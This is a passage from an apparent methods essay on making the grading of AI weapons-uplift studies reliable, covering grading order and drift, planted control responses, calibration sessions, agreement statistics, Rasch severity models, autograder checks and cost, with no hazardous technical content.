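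Glöckner's argument applies to weapons grading if graders choose what to read next. Someone with 20 minutes left will probably pick a short plan and leave a long one for the next session. AI-assisted answers were often longer in OpenAI's trial, so graders might be fresher when they read the AI-assisted plans. Organisers can prevent this by giving out plans in a fixed order, allowing no skipping, and ending each session after a set number of plans.

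### How one answer affects the next

Contrast can change scores even if a grader's average standard stays the same. Pei and colleagues describe a study by Vives and others of high-stakes hiring, in which candidates were less likely to pass if the evaluators had just been generous to someone else. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, researchers showed people pairs of similar legal cases in one order or the reverse. The order made a statistically significant difference in both civil and criminal cases.

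Most of those participants were laypeople, and the researchers had chosen pairs that prompted different intuitions. Consecutive weapons plans would often be more alike, so contrast might be weaker. Judgments can also shift toward the previous one. Meier and colleagues found that judges were more likely to grant parole if they had granted it to the previous prisoner, although this pattern could also arise if similar cases tended to be heard consecutively.

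In an uplift study, contrast matters most if the order follows a pattern. Suppose internet-only plans average 4.0 and AI-assisted plans 4.5, for an overall average of 4.25. A grader takes off 0.1 points for each point the previous plan was above that average, and adds 0.1 for each point it was below. If the grader reads all the plans from one condition first, the measured difference is about 0.45 instead of 0.5. If the conditions strictly alternate, it is about 0.55. In random order, it stays at 0.5 on average.

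### How much weapons graders have to read

Gupta and colleagues do not report how many plans each grader scored in the Amazon study, but the published group sizes allow an estimate. Counting the crossover participants' plans twice gives 182 chemical plans, 184 biological, 163 radiological and 180 nuclear, or 709 in total. Each plan received two technical ratings, so the 46 technical specialists listed would have given 1,418 ratings, an average of about 31 each.

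This figure is a minimum because disputed plans received extra ratings. It also counts some people twice because the radiological and nuclear panels had largely the same members. If the same 11 specialists graded both domains, they averaged about 62 plans each. The 32 operational graders averaged at least 44 plans each.

Each plan also needed many separate scores. Chemical and biological plans covered five stages. If technical graders gave three scores for each stage and two for the whole plan, each of these plans required 17 scores, and an average workload came to about 520. Someone who graded both radiological and nuclear plans, which had four stages each, would have given roughly 840. The first grader in OpenAI's trial gave about 1,500 scores, three for each answer, though the answers were shorter.

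These are calculations from published figures, and no trial reports how long the grading took. If each plan took 45 minutes, 31 plans would take about 23 hours and 62 plans about 47 hours, or roughly four and eight working days on the best schedule in the study by Ling and colleagues.

No weapons evaluation appears to have published scores by position in the grading order or by time. Gupta and colleagues do not describe the order in which graders read the plans or how long their sessions lasted. Order could have mattered, because participants wrote the revised plans on a later day than the originals. If graders read the plans as they arrived and grew harsher over time, the benefit of revising with AI would look smaller than it was.

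Organisers could publish this information without revealing anything dangerous. A grading platform can record when a grader opens each plan, first saves a score and last changes it. Recording the first save and the last change separately would avoid the problem in the Canvas data. A chart of average scores by grading position, drawn separately for each condition, would show whether the conditions were evenly spread and whether scores rose or fell.

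### A worked example of drift

Suppose a grader scores 100 equally good answers, 50 from each condition, and becomes 0.02 points harsher with each answer. If all the answers from one condition come first, the two conditions' average positions are 50 places apart, which creates a false gap of 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 point. A gain of that size counted as material uplift on the Amazon study's 11-point scales. At the slower rate suggested by the Canvas data, 0.008 points per answer, the gap would be 0.4 points.

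The table compares this with other orders. "Typically" means one standard deviation, so the gap will be larger about a third of the time.

| Order of the 100 answers | False gap |
|---|---|
| All of one condition, then all of the other | 1.0 |
| Fully random | 0 on average, typically 0.12 either way |
| Strictly alternating | 0.02 |
| Random within blocks of ten, with five from each condition | 0 on average, typically 0.01 either way |

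A random order removes the bias on average, but any single shuffle may still put more answers from one condition near the end. With 12 graders who all drifted at this rate, giving each a separate random order would reduce the typical gap from 0.12 to about 0.03. If the platform shuffled the answers once and gave everyone the same order, adding graders would not reduce the gap.

None of these orders stops the grader from becoming harsher. Whichever order the organisers choose, the answers score an average of about 1 point lower than they would have under the grader's starting standard, which would still distort any comparison with a fixed threshold.

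### Choosing a schedule

Random order within small blocks is probably the best choice for comparing conditions. It controls steady drift much better than a full shuffle, and it is less predictable than strict alternation. With strict alternation, a grader who noticed the pattern and identified one plan's condition would know all the others. Organisers shouldn't tell graders the block size, because a grader who knew it could count the AI-assisted plans in a block and work out the condition of the rest.

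This arithmetic is the main argument for random or mixed orders. Pei and colleagues recommend shuffling students' work, and their comparison of forward and backward grading suggests this would help, but they did not test it in a trial. Shuffling also can't make a tired grader more accurate. If fatigue leads graders to miss errors equally in both conditions, the comparison may stay fair while the scores become less reliable.

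Session limits have the strongest direct evidence, from the ETS experiment. There is less evidence for breaks on their own. The best ETS schedule combined a six-hour day with two-hour sessions, so it doesn't show how much the breaks alone contributed. In the parole data, approval rates recovered after breaks, but Glöckner's simulation produces some of the same recovery, because the long cases that judges postpone come first in the next session. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges but did not test them.

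Two hours would be a reasonable upper limit on grading sessions for weapons evaluations until someone tests shorter ones. Many specialists grade alongside other jobs and may prefer to finish everything in one weekend. Organisers could enforce the limit by having the platform close after each session, but they would also need to allow enough days for the work.

Grading one stage of every plan before starting the next stage can limit the halo effect, and it may help a grader apply the same standard to every plan. Neither the Canvas nor the ETS study compared this method with grading whole plans, so the evidence that it reduces drift is weak. Graders would have to read each plan again before estimating its overall chance of success.

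Organisers who use this method should reshuffle the plans for each stage. In the Canvas data, students whose work usually came late in the queue also received lower final course grades. A weapons plan graded last at every stage could likewise lose a few marks each time, and it would lose fewer overall if its position varied.

Drift can also happen between evaluations. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, describe it as a change in how raters interpret and use scoring criteria, during a scoring period or across several. If graders had become harsher by the time the Amazon study's developer retested its model, some of the improvement could have come from the grading. Having the same graders rescore some of the original plans alongside the new ones would have revealed this, whereas shuffling the new plans would not.

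## Control responses, calibration sets and repeated answers

Shuffling the plans spreads drift evenly over the conditions, but it doesn't show whether the graders' standards were right in the first place. To check that, organisers need control responses, which are answers whose quality they already know. They can mix these in with the real plans so that graders score them without knowing which are tests.

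### Answers planted among the plans

Different planted answers reveal different errors.

| Planted answer | What organisers compare | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Strong answer by an expert | The grader's score and the agreed score | Severity |
| Good answer with one added error | Scores with and without the error | Careless reading, or fluent prose that hides mistakes |
| Human answers among AI ones | Scores for human and AI answers of equal agreed quality | Differential bias |
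| Same answer shown twice | One grader's first and second scores | Chance error and drift |
| Same content in two styles | Scores for the two versions | Bias for or against length, polish or an AI-like style |

A strong expert answer would have been a useful control in the Beam trial, where most plans scored zero. If the grader had also given zero to a plan that other specialists thought workable, readers would have known that the standard was too strict. One control response isn't enough, though, because ratings vary by chance. If a single rating is typically off by 1.5 points, a grader's average over ten control responses is still typically off by about 0.5. Ten responses could therefore reveal a grader who marks a full point too low, but wouldn't reliably reveal one who marks half a point too low.

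Before adding an error to a good answer, organisers need a specialist to confirm that the error would ruin the plan. They may also find it hard to tell whether a grader noticed it. Gupta and colleagues asked their technical graders not to supply missing details or identify wrong steps, only to reflect them in the scores. This avoids having anyone write corrections to a weapons plan, but it means a low score could be a response to something other than the added error. Organisers can address this by giving other graders the same plan without the error and comparing the average scores.

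Evaluators could also put the same error into one plan that looks AI-written and another that doesn't. If graders penalise the error more often in the first, they are probably reading suspected AI work more critically, much as Mahoney's reviewers did with results they disliked.

Adding human answers to a grading set is most useful when a model wrote all the others. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that three specialists "blind-scored" one model's answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. If the specialists knew they were testing an AI model, mixing in human answers would have made them less sure who wrote each one. The human answers would also have needed agreed scores, because otherwise a gap between human and AI scores might reflect a real difference in quality rather than bias.

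Showing a grader the same answer twice measures chance error. If the two scores typically differ by 1.4 points, a single score is typically off by about 1.0 (1.4 divided by the square root of 2). Placing one copy early and the other late also measures drift in the grader's standards. But a grader who recognises the answer may repeat the earlier score, so the copies should be several days apart. Repeats can't reveal a consistent bias, because a grader who marks down chatbot-like writing will do so both times.

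To test whether writing style affects grades, organisers can write the same facts and steps in two styles, one like a chatbot's and one like a person's notes. Different graders should read the two versions, and every grader should get an equal mix of styles, so that differences in graders' severity cancel out. As with any paraphrase, a specialist outside the panel has to check that the rewriting didn't change the content.

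### How examination programmes monitor graders

Large examination programmes have used pre-scored answers for years. McClellan, who directed research on human scoring at the testing organisation ETS, describes its methods in *Constructed-Response Scoring* (2010). Content experts choose clear examples of every score level, and at least two experts verify each score independently. The programme then mixes these answers into ordinary scoring and disguises them as far as possible.

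A grader who gives a control response the wrong score has to discuss it with an experienced scoring leader, who then checks more of the grader's other work. If the problem persists, the programme can remove the grader, cancel all their scores and have others score the answers again.

Scoring leaders also recheck random samples of every grader's work. These checks matter because the pre-scored answers, as McClellan points out, are clear examples rather than borderline cases. In a weapons evaluation, the borderline plans determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

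Current graders rescore some answers from an earlier examination to detect changes in grading. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes one way of choosing these answers, taking equal numbers from each score level. That would suit weapons evaluations, because strong plans are rare and a random sample might contain too few to show whether graders had become harsher on them.

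A weapons evaluation with a dozen specialists can't replace a grader as easily as ETS can. Removing one could also change the result, so organisers should write the rule for removing graders in advance and have someone who doesn't know the conditions apply it. Otherwise, they might be tempted to remove whoever gave inconvenient scores.

Forensic laboratories use a similar check called a proficiency test. In an open test, examiners know they are being tested and may take unusual care. In a blind test, the laboratory disguises an invented case with a known answer as ordinary work and sends it through the usual channels. A blind test also checks how staff receive and record evidence, but a convincing case takes a lot of effort to prepare. Weapons evaluators can do this more easily because a planted plan only has to resemble the other plans in the queue.

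### A calibration session step by step

A calibration session based on the ETS procedure would take place before live grading and run as follows:

1. **Training.** Graders read the rubric and several answers with agreed marks, along with the reasons for each mark. In the state examinations run by the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, scorers also have to answer each question themselves.
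2. **Private scoring.** Each grader scores a new set of answers alone, so that nobody anchors on a colleague's score.
3. **Comparison.** The session leader collects the scores and then reveals the agreed marks.
4. **Discussion.** Graders explain any differences by pointing to the rubric and the answer. The leader notes where the rubric is unclear.
5. **Rescoring.** Graders score another set privately. Scoring the same answers again would mostly test whether they remembered the discussion.
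6. **Pass mark.** Graders who don't match the agreed marks closely enough get more training and one more attempt. At ETS, anyone who fails twice can't score during that shift.
7. **Rechecks.** Graders take a short test again later. ETS required one at the start of every shift when McClellan wrote.

A short calibration test can misclassify a grader. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, had 45 raters score 75 essays with known correct scores and then another 100. Raters who did better on the first set tended to do better on the second. A test of ten essays classified raters the same way as the full set of 75 in 87 percent of cases. At that rate, it would misclassify one or two members of a 12-person panel. Few weapons graders could read 75 extra plans, but they could score more single stages than whole plans.

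Graders may not need daily rechecks. Wendler and colleagues studied 46 experienced essay raters and found that the effect of calibration on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring. Weapons graders may need more frequent checks, because most of them will be using the rubric for the first time.

Training doesn't guarantee agreement. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study practised together for 90 minutes and still applied different standards. But Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) found in *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* that trained undergraduates could reach substantial agreement with an instructor and maintain it. Statistics questions probably leave graders less room to apply different standards than mental health advice does.

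### Checking the agreed marks

Graders who learn to match an instructor, as Beckman and colleagues' students did, also learn the instructor's mistakes. In a weapons evaluation, the organisers might agree that a plan deserves 3 out of 10 because they believe one step is beyond a novice. A specialist who knows an easier method might give it 7 and be excluded for failing the calibration test. The remaining graders would agree more closely, but the panel would have lost the grader who scored the plan correctly.

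Graders should therefore be able to challenge an agreed mark, and a specialist from outside the session should decide whether to change it. Marks can also go out of date. McClellan gives the example of Pluto's reclassification, which changed the correct answer to some science questions.

Organisers can't check an agreed mark by building a weapon, but they can test graders' judgement on harmless work, such as the laboratory tasks that Hong and colleagues used. They could ask novices to write plans for these tasks, have the panel score the plans, and then have someone follow each plan exactly as written. If plans that scored 7 worked no more often than plans that scored 4, the panel would need to revise its standard.

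*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) made a comparable check on biology tasks with verifiable results. Of 770 attempts, 94.2 percent earned some credit under a rubric, but far fewer passed strict checking of their final results. Very high rubric scores went with more correct results, but small or moderate differences in score did not reliably measure scientific quality. A one-point gain in an uplift study might be just as hard to interpret.

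Published protocols are a cheaper source of agreed marks. Organisers can take a harmless procedure that is known to work and make a second version with a step missing or a quantity changed. The original should score higher. However, specialists may recognise a well-known protocol. Published protocols also sometimes leave out practical details, so a low completeness score for the original isn't necessarily a mistake.

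For parts of a plan that nobody can test, such as avoiding the police, two panels could set the marks independently, preferably with members from different employers and with different views on AI. If the panels disagree on a mark, it is too uncertain to use for passing or failing graders, and even a mark they agree on may be wrong because similar training led both panels to the same mistake.

Calibration should also focus on factual criteria and exclude estimates of a whole plan's success. If the Amazon study's organisers had trained both panels to match one agreed number, readers would not have learned how much the panels' estimates for biological plans differed.

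### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is how often two graders give the same score, but it can be misleading when most answers deserve the same score. In an invented example, two graders decide whether each of 100 plans passes one item on a rubric. Both fail 86 plans, both pass 2, and they disagree about 12. They agree on 88 percent of the plans, mainly because nearly every plan fails.

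Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each grader in the example passes 8 plans, they would disagree about 14.8 percent of the time by chance. Alpha is therefore 1 − 12/14.8, or about 0.19, which is very poor agreement.

Percentage agreement and alpha can also differ a lot in practice. In *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), three clinicians checked an autograder's work on templates for medical consultations. They agreed exactly on 86.9 percent of items, but alpha was only 0.612. A trial like Beam's, where most plans scored zero, could easily show high percentage agreement even if the graders agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

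The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, suits numerical scales better. One version ignores consistent differences in how severely graders score, and another counts them as disagreement. If one grader always scores one point lower than another and the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the first version gives a perfect 1.0 and the second gives 0.89. A study that compares scores with a fixed danger threshold needs the second version, because a grader's severity can change the verdict.

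Reports should also state whether the correlation is for single ratings or for an average of several. If single ratings have a correlation of 0.27, close to the psychiatrists' result, the average of four ratings has a correlation of about 0.60. A developer that published only the 0.60 could make the graders seem far more consistent than they were.

None of these statistics reveals a mistake that all the graders share. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, had three language models rate how much harm AI agents had done on a seven-level scale. The models agreed closely (alpha = 0.91), but all three rated every case from the top level, which covers chains of increasingly harmful actions, two levels too low.

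Those cases were too rare to reduce alpha much. Owiredu-Ashley found the error only because a separate program had also rated every case using the record of the agents' actions. Weapons evaluators have no such program, so control responses are their best chance of finding a similar error.

### Estimating severity separately from quality

If one grader's plans average 5.5 and another's average 4.5, the second grader may be harsher or may have received worse plans. Plans that both have scored can show which explanation is right. If the second grader scores those plans 0.8 points lower on average than the first does, most of the one-point gap comes from harsher grading.

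The many-facet Rasch model makes this comparison for all the graders, plans and criteria at once. If a plan has an even chance of getting 6 rather than 5 from an average grader, that chance falls to 27 percent with a grader who is one unit more severe on the model's scale. After estimating each grader's severity, the model can estimate what every plan would have scored with an average grader.

This works only if enough shared plans connect the graders. If each plan gets two ratings, organisers should vary the pairs of graders rather than always pairing the same two people. A calibration set also connects graders, because everyone scores it. But graders who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so hidden control responses are better for this purpose.

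*LLM Judges as Raters* applied the model to 12 language models that scored Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all similar, but the harshest and most lenient language models differed by up to 219 points. A correlation can miss such differences because it shows only whether graders rank the essays in a similar way. Between 30 and 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the correctable error.

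Training human raters can also work well. Two trained human raters in the same study differed in severity by about 1 percent of the scale on a set of English essays, while the language models were spread over 15 to 33 percent.

Researchers can add a term to the Rasch model for graders who treat one condition differently. This term would identify a specialist who is harsher on AI-assisted plans than colleagues are. But if the whole panel marks those plans 0.4 points too low, the model will estimate that they are 0.4 points worse. Only scores from outside the panel, such as the agreed marks on control responses, can distinguish a bias shared by the panel from a real difference in quality.

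### How many pairs a style test needs

To find a shared 0.4-point penalty for a chatbot-like style, organisers can compare pairs of answers with the same content. The number of pairs depends on the size of the effect and on how much the differences between paired scores vary:

*pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of differences / effect)²*

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and an effect of 0.4, the formula gives 7.84 × 6.25, or about 49 pairs. An exact calculation for small samples adds two or three pairs.

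| Effect on the score | Pairs if differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 | Pairs if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 196 | 441 |
| 0.4 points | 49 | 110 |
| 0.6 points | 22 | 49 |
| 1.0 point | 8 | 18 |

A standard deviation of 1.0 may be too low. If different graders read the two versions and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the differences have a standard deviation of about 2.1, and the test needs about 221 pairs. At 45 minutes per plan, that is about 330 hours of reading, compared with about 74 hours for 49 pairs. If graders read single stages that take ten minutes each, the larger test would also take about 74 hours.

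The pairs also need to come from different plans, because scores for 49 rewritten versions of one plan would mostly show how graders react to that plan.

### Autograders as a second check

An autograder can score every answer again in minutes. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one used at RAND to score 11 language models on biology knowledge and instructions for common laboratory techniques. Preliminary checks suggested it matched human experts, but Persaud and colleagues called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

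Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested newer autograders on 48 of the biology answers from that work. They treated the average score from three PhD biologists as correct. The best autograder, GPT-4.1 with the experts' own rubric in a single prompt, was off by 12 percent of the scale on average. More elaborate methods did no better with that model.

Three research assistants with little training in biology were off by 19 percent. After Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual graders, the autograder's advantage was only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The study was too small to detect an advantage below 8 points.

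An error of 12 percent is 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, more than the one-point gain that the Amazon study required. The biology test can't show whether such errors favour one condition, because a single model, Mistral-7B, wrote all 48 answers. An autograder could match the experts on these answers and still score AI-assisted plans too high relative to human ones.

Later studies have looked for particular grader preferences, such as for answers of a certain length. *NoeVera* (2026) used autograders from two model families to evaluate an AI system, then adjusted the scores to estimate what they would have been if every answer were 1,240 words long. The adjustment changed the system's scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and left the rankings unchanged. An uplift study would still need its own check for the effect of length.

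An autograder may also favour its own answers or those of related models. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) found little sign of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human annotators about equally well when it graded its own short answers and when it graded GPT-4o's. But the annotators were comparing each answer with a reference answer, which leaves little room for favouritism compared with grading long plans that have no reference answer.

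Average scores can hide such a preference. In *LabCompiler* (2026), two experts graded 30 percent of the answers on laboratory protocols without knowing the model or the autograder's scores. The average expert and autograder scores differed by less than 2 percentage points on every task. An autograder that marked half the answers 10 points too high and the other half 10 points too low would also match the experts' average. Organisers should therefore compare the scores separately for each condition and each model.

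An autograder chosen as the best of several can also look slightly better than it is. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a test of reasoning, compared five autograder prompts on sample answers that researchers had written and five people had marked. It kept the prompt that best matched the human marks, with 87.4 percent agreement, compared with 88.6 percent between humans. That prompt's small lead over the others may be partly luck, so a fair test would use new answers.

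Autograders need calibration too. *SGHA* (2026) first tested five of them on deliberately vague and well-specified research ideas, to check that they applied the rubric in the right direction. The check also has to be repeated, because models change. *LLM Judges as Raters* examined five changes of model version, and all five altered severity, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. Without a repeat check, a developer that updated its autograder between a test and a retest could mistake a harsher autograder for a safer model.

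Averaging several scores from the same autograder makes the result more stable but leaves any consistent bias in place.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that, after careful comparison with fully human grading, AI systems could score plans first and human experts could then validate the scores. To avoid anchoring, the experts should still submit their own scores before seeing the AI scores. Organisers could then ask another expert to read the plans where the AI and panel scores differ most.

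### Specialists, hazardous text and cost

The same few specialists would have to set the agreed marks, write the control responses and grade the plans. Anyone who had set the marks would recognize those answers when grading them. If two members of a 12-person panel prepared the calibration set, the other ten would each have 20 percent more plans to grade. Retired specialists or experts from another country's government could prepare the set instead, but they might need security clearance.

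A strong, complete plan written by an expert could be the most dangerous document in the study. Organisers can reduce the risk by using separate stages of a plan, harmless tasks, or plans that contain a fatal error. Discussion in a calibration session is also hazardous, because explaining why a plan lost marks can amount to explaining how to fix it. Graders could hold that discussion in person and record only the scores.

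Secrecy makes outside checking harder. Dev and colleagues withheld their biology rubrics because the content was sensitive, so readers can't judge whether the criteria were sound. An independent body with access could check the agreed marks. Using an autograder may also mean sending hazardous plans to another company's servers, unless the developer runs the model itself.

Money is probably the smaller obstacle. If 12 graders each graded ten control plans, at 45 minutes per plan, the work would take about 90 hours in total. At the $60 an hour that Dev and colleagues paid their non-specialist graders, this would cost $5,400. Specialists would charge more, but even several times that amount is small next to the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The autograder was far cheaper, at about 16 cents for all 48 biology answers.

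### Which checks weapons evaluations report

Published weapons evaluations mostly rely on having more than one person score each answer, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes only one grader.

None of the OpenAI, RAND, Amazon and Beam trials reports an agreement statistic. None reports mixing in control responses with agreed scores, requiring graders to pass a calibration test, repeating answers or showing the same content in two styles. The Amazon paper mentions a "calibration test" in one recommendation but doesn't describe one for its own graders.

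Some organisers may have used these checks without publishing them. Most of the results would be safe to release. A developer could report the average score graders gave to control responses, the agreed average, and the number of planted errors graders missed, without describing any step of a plan.
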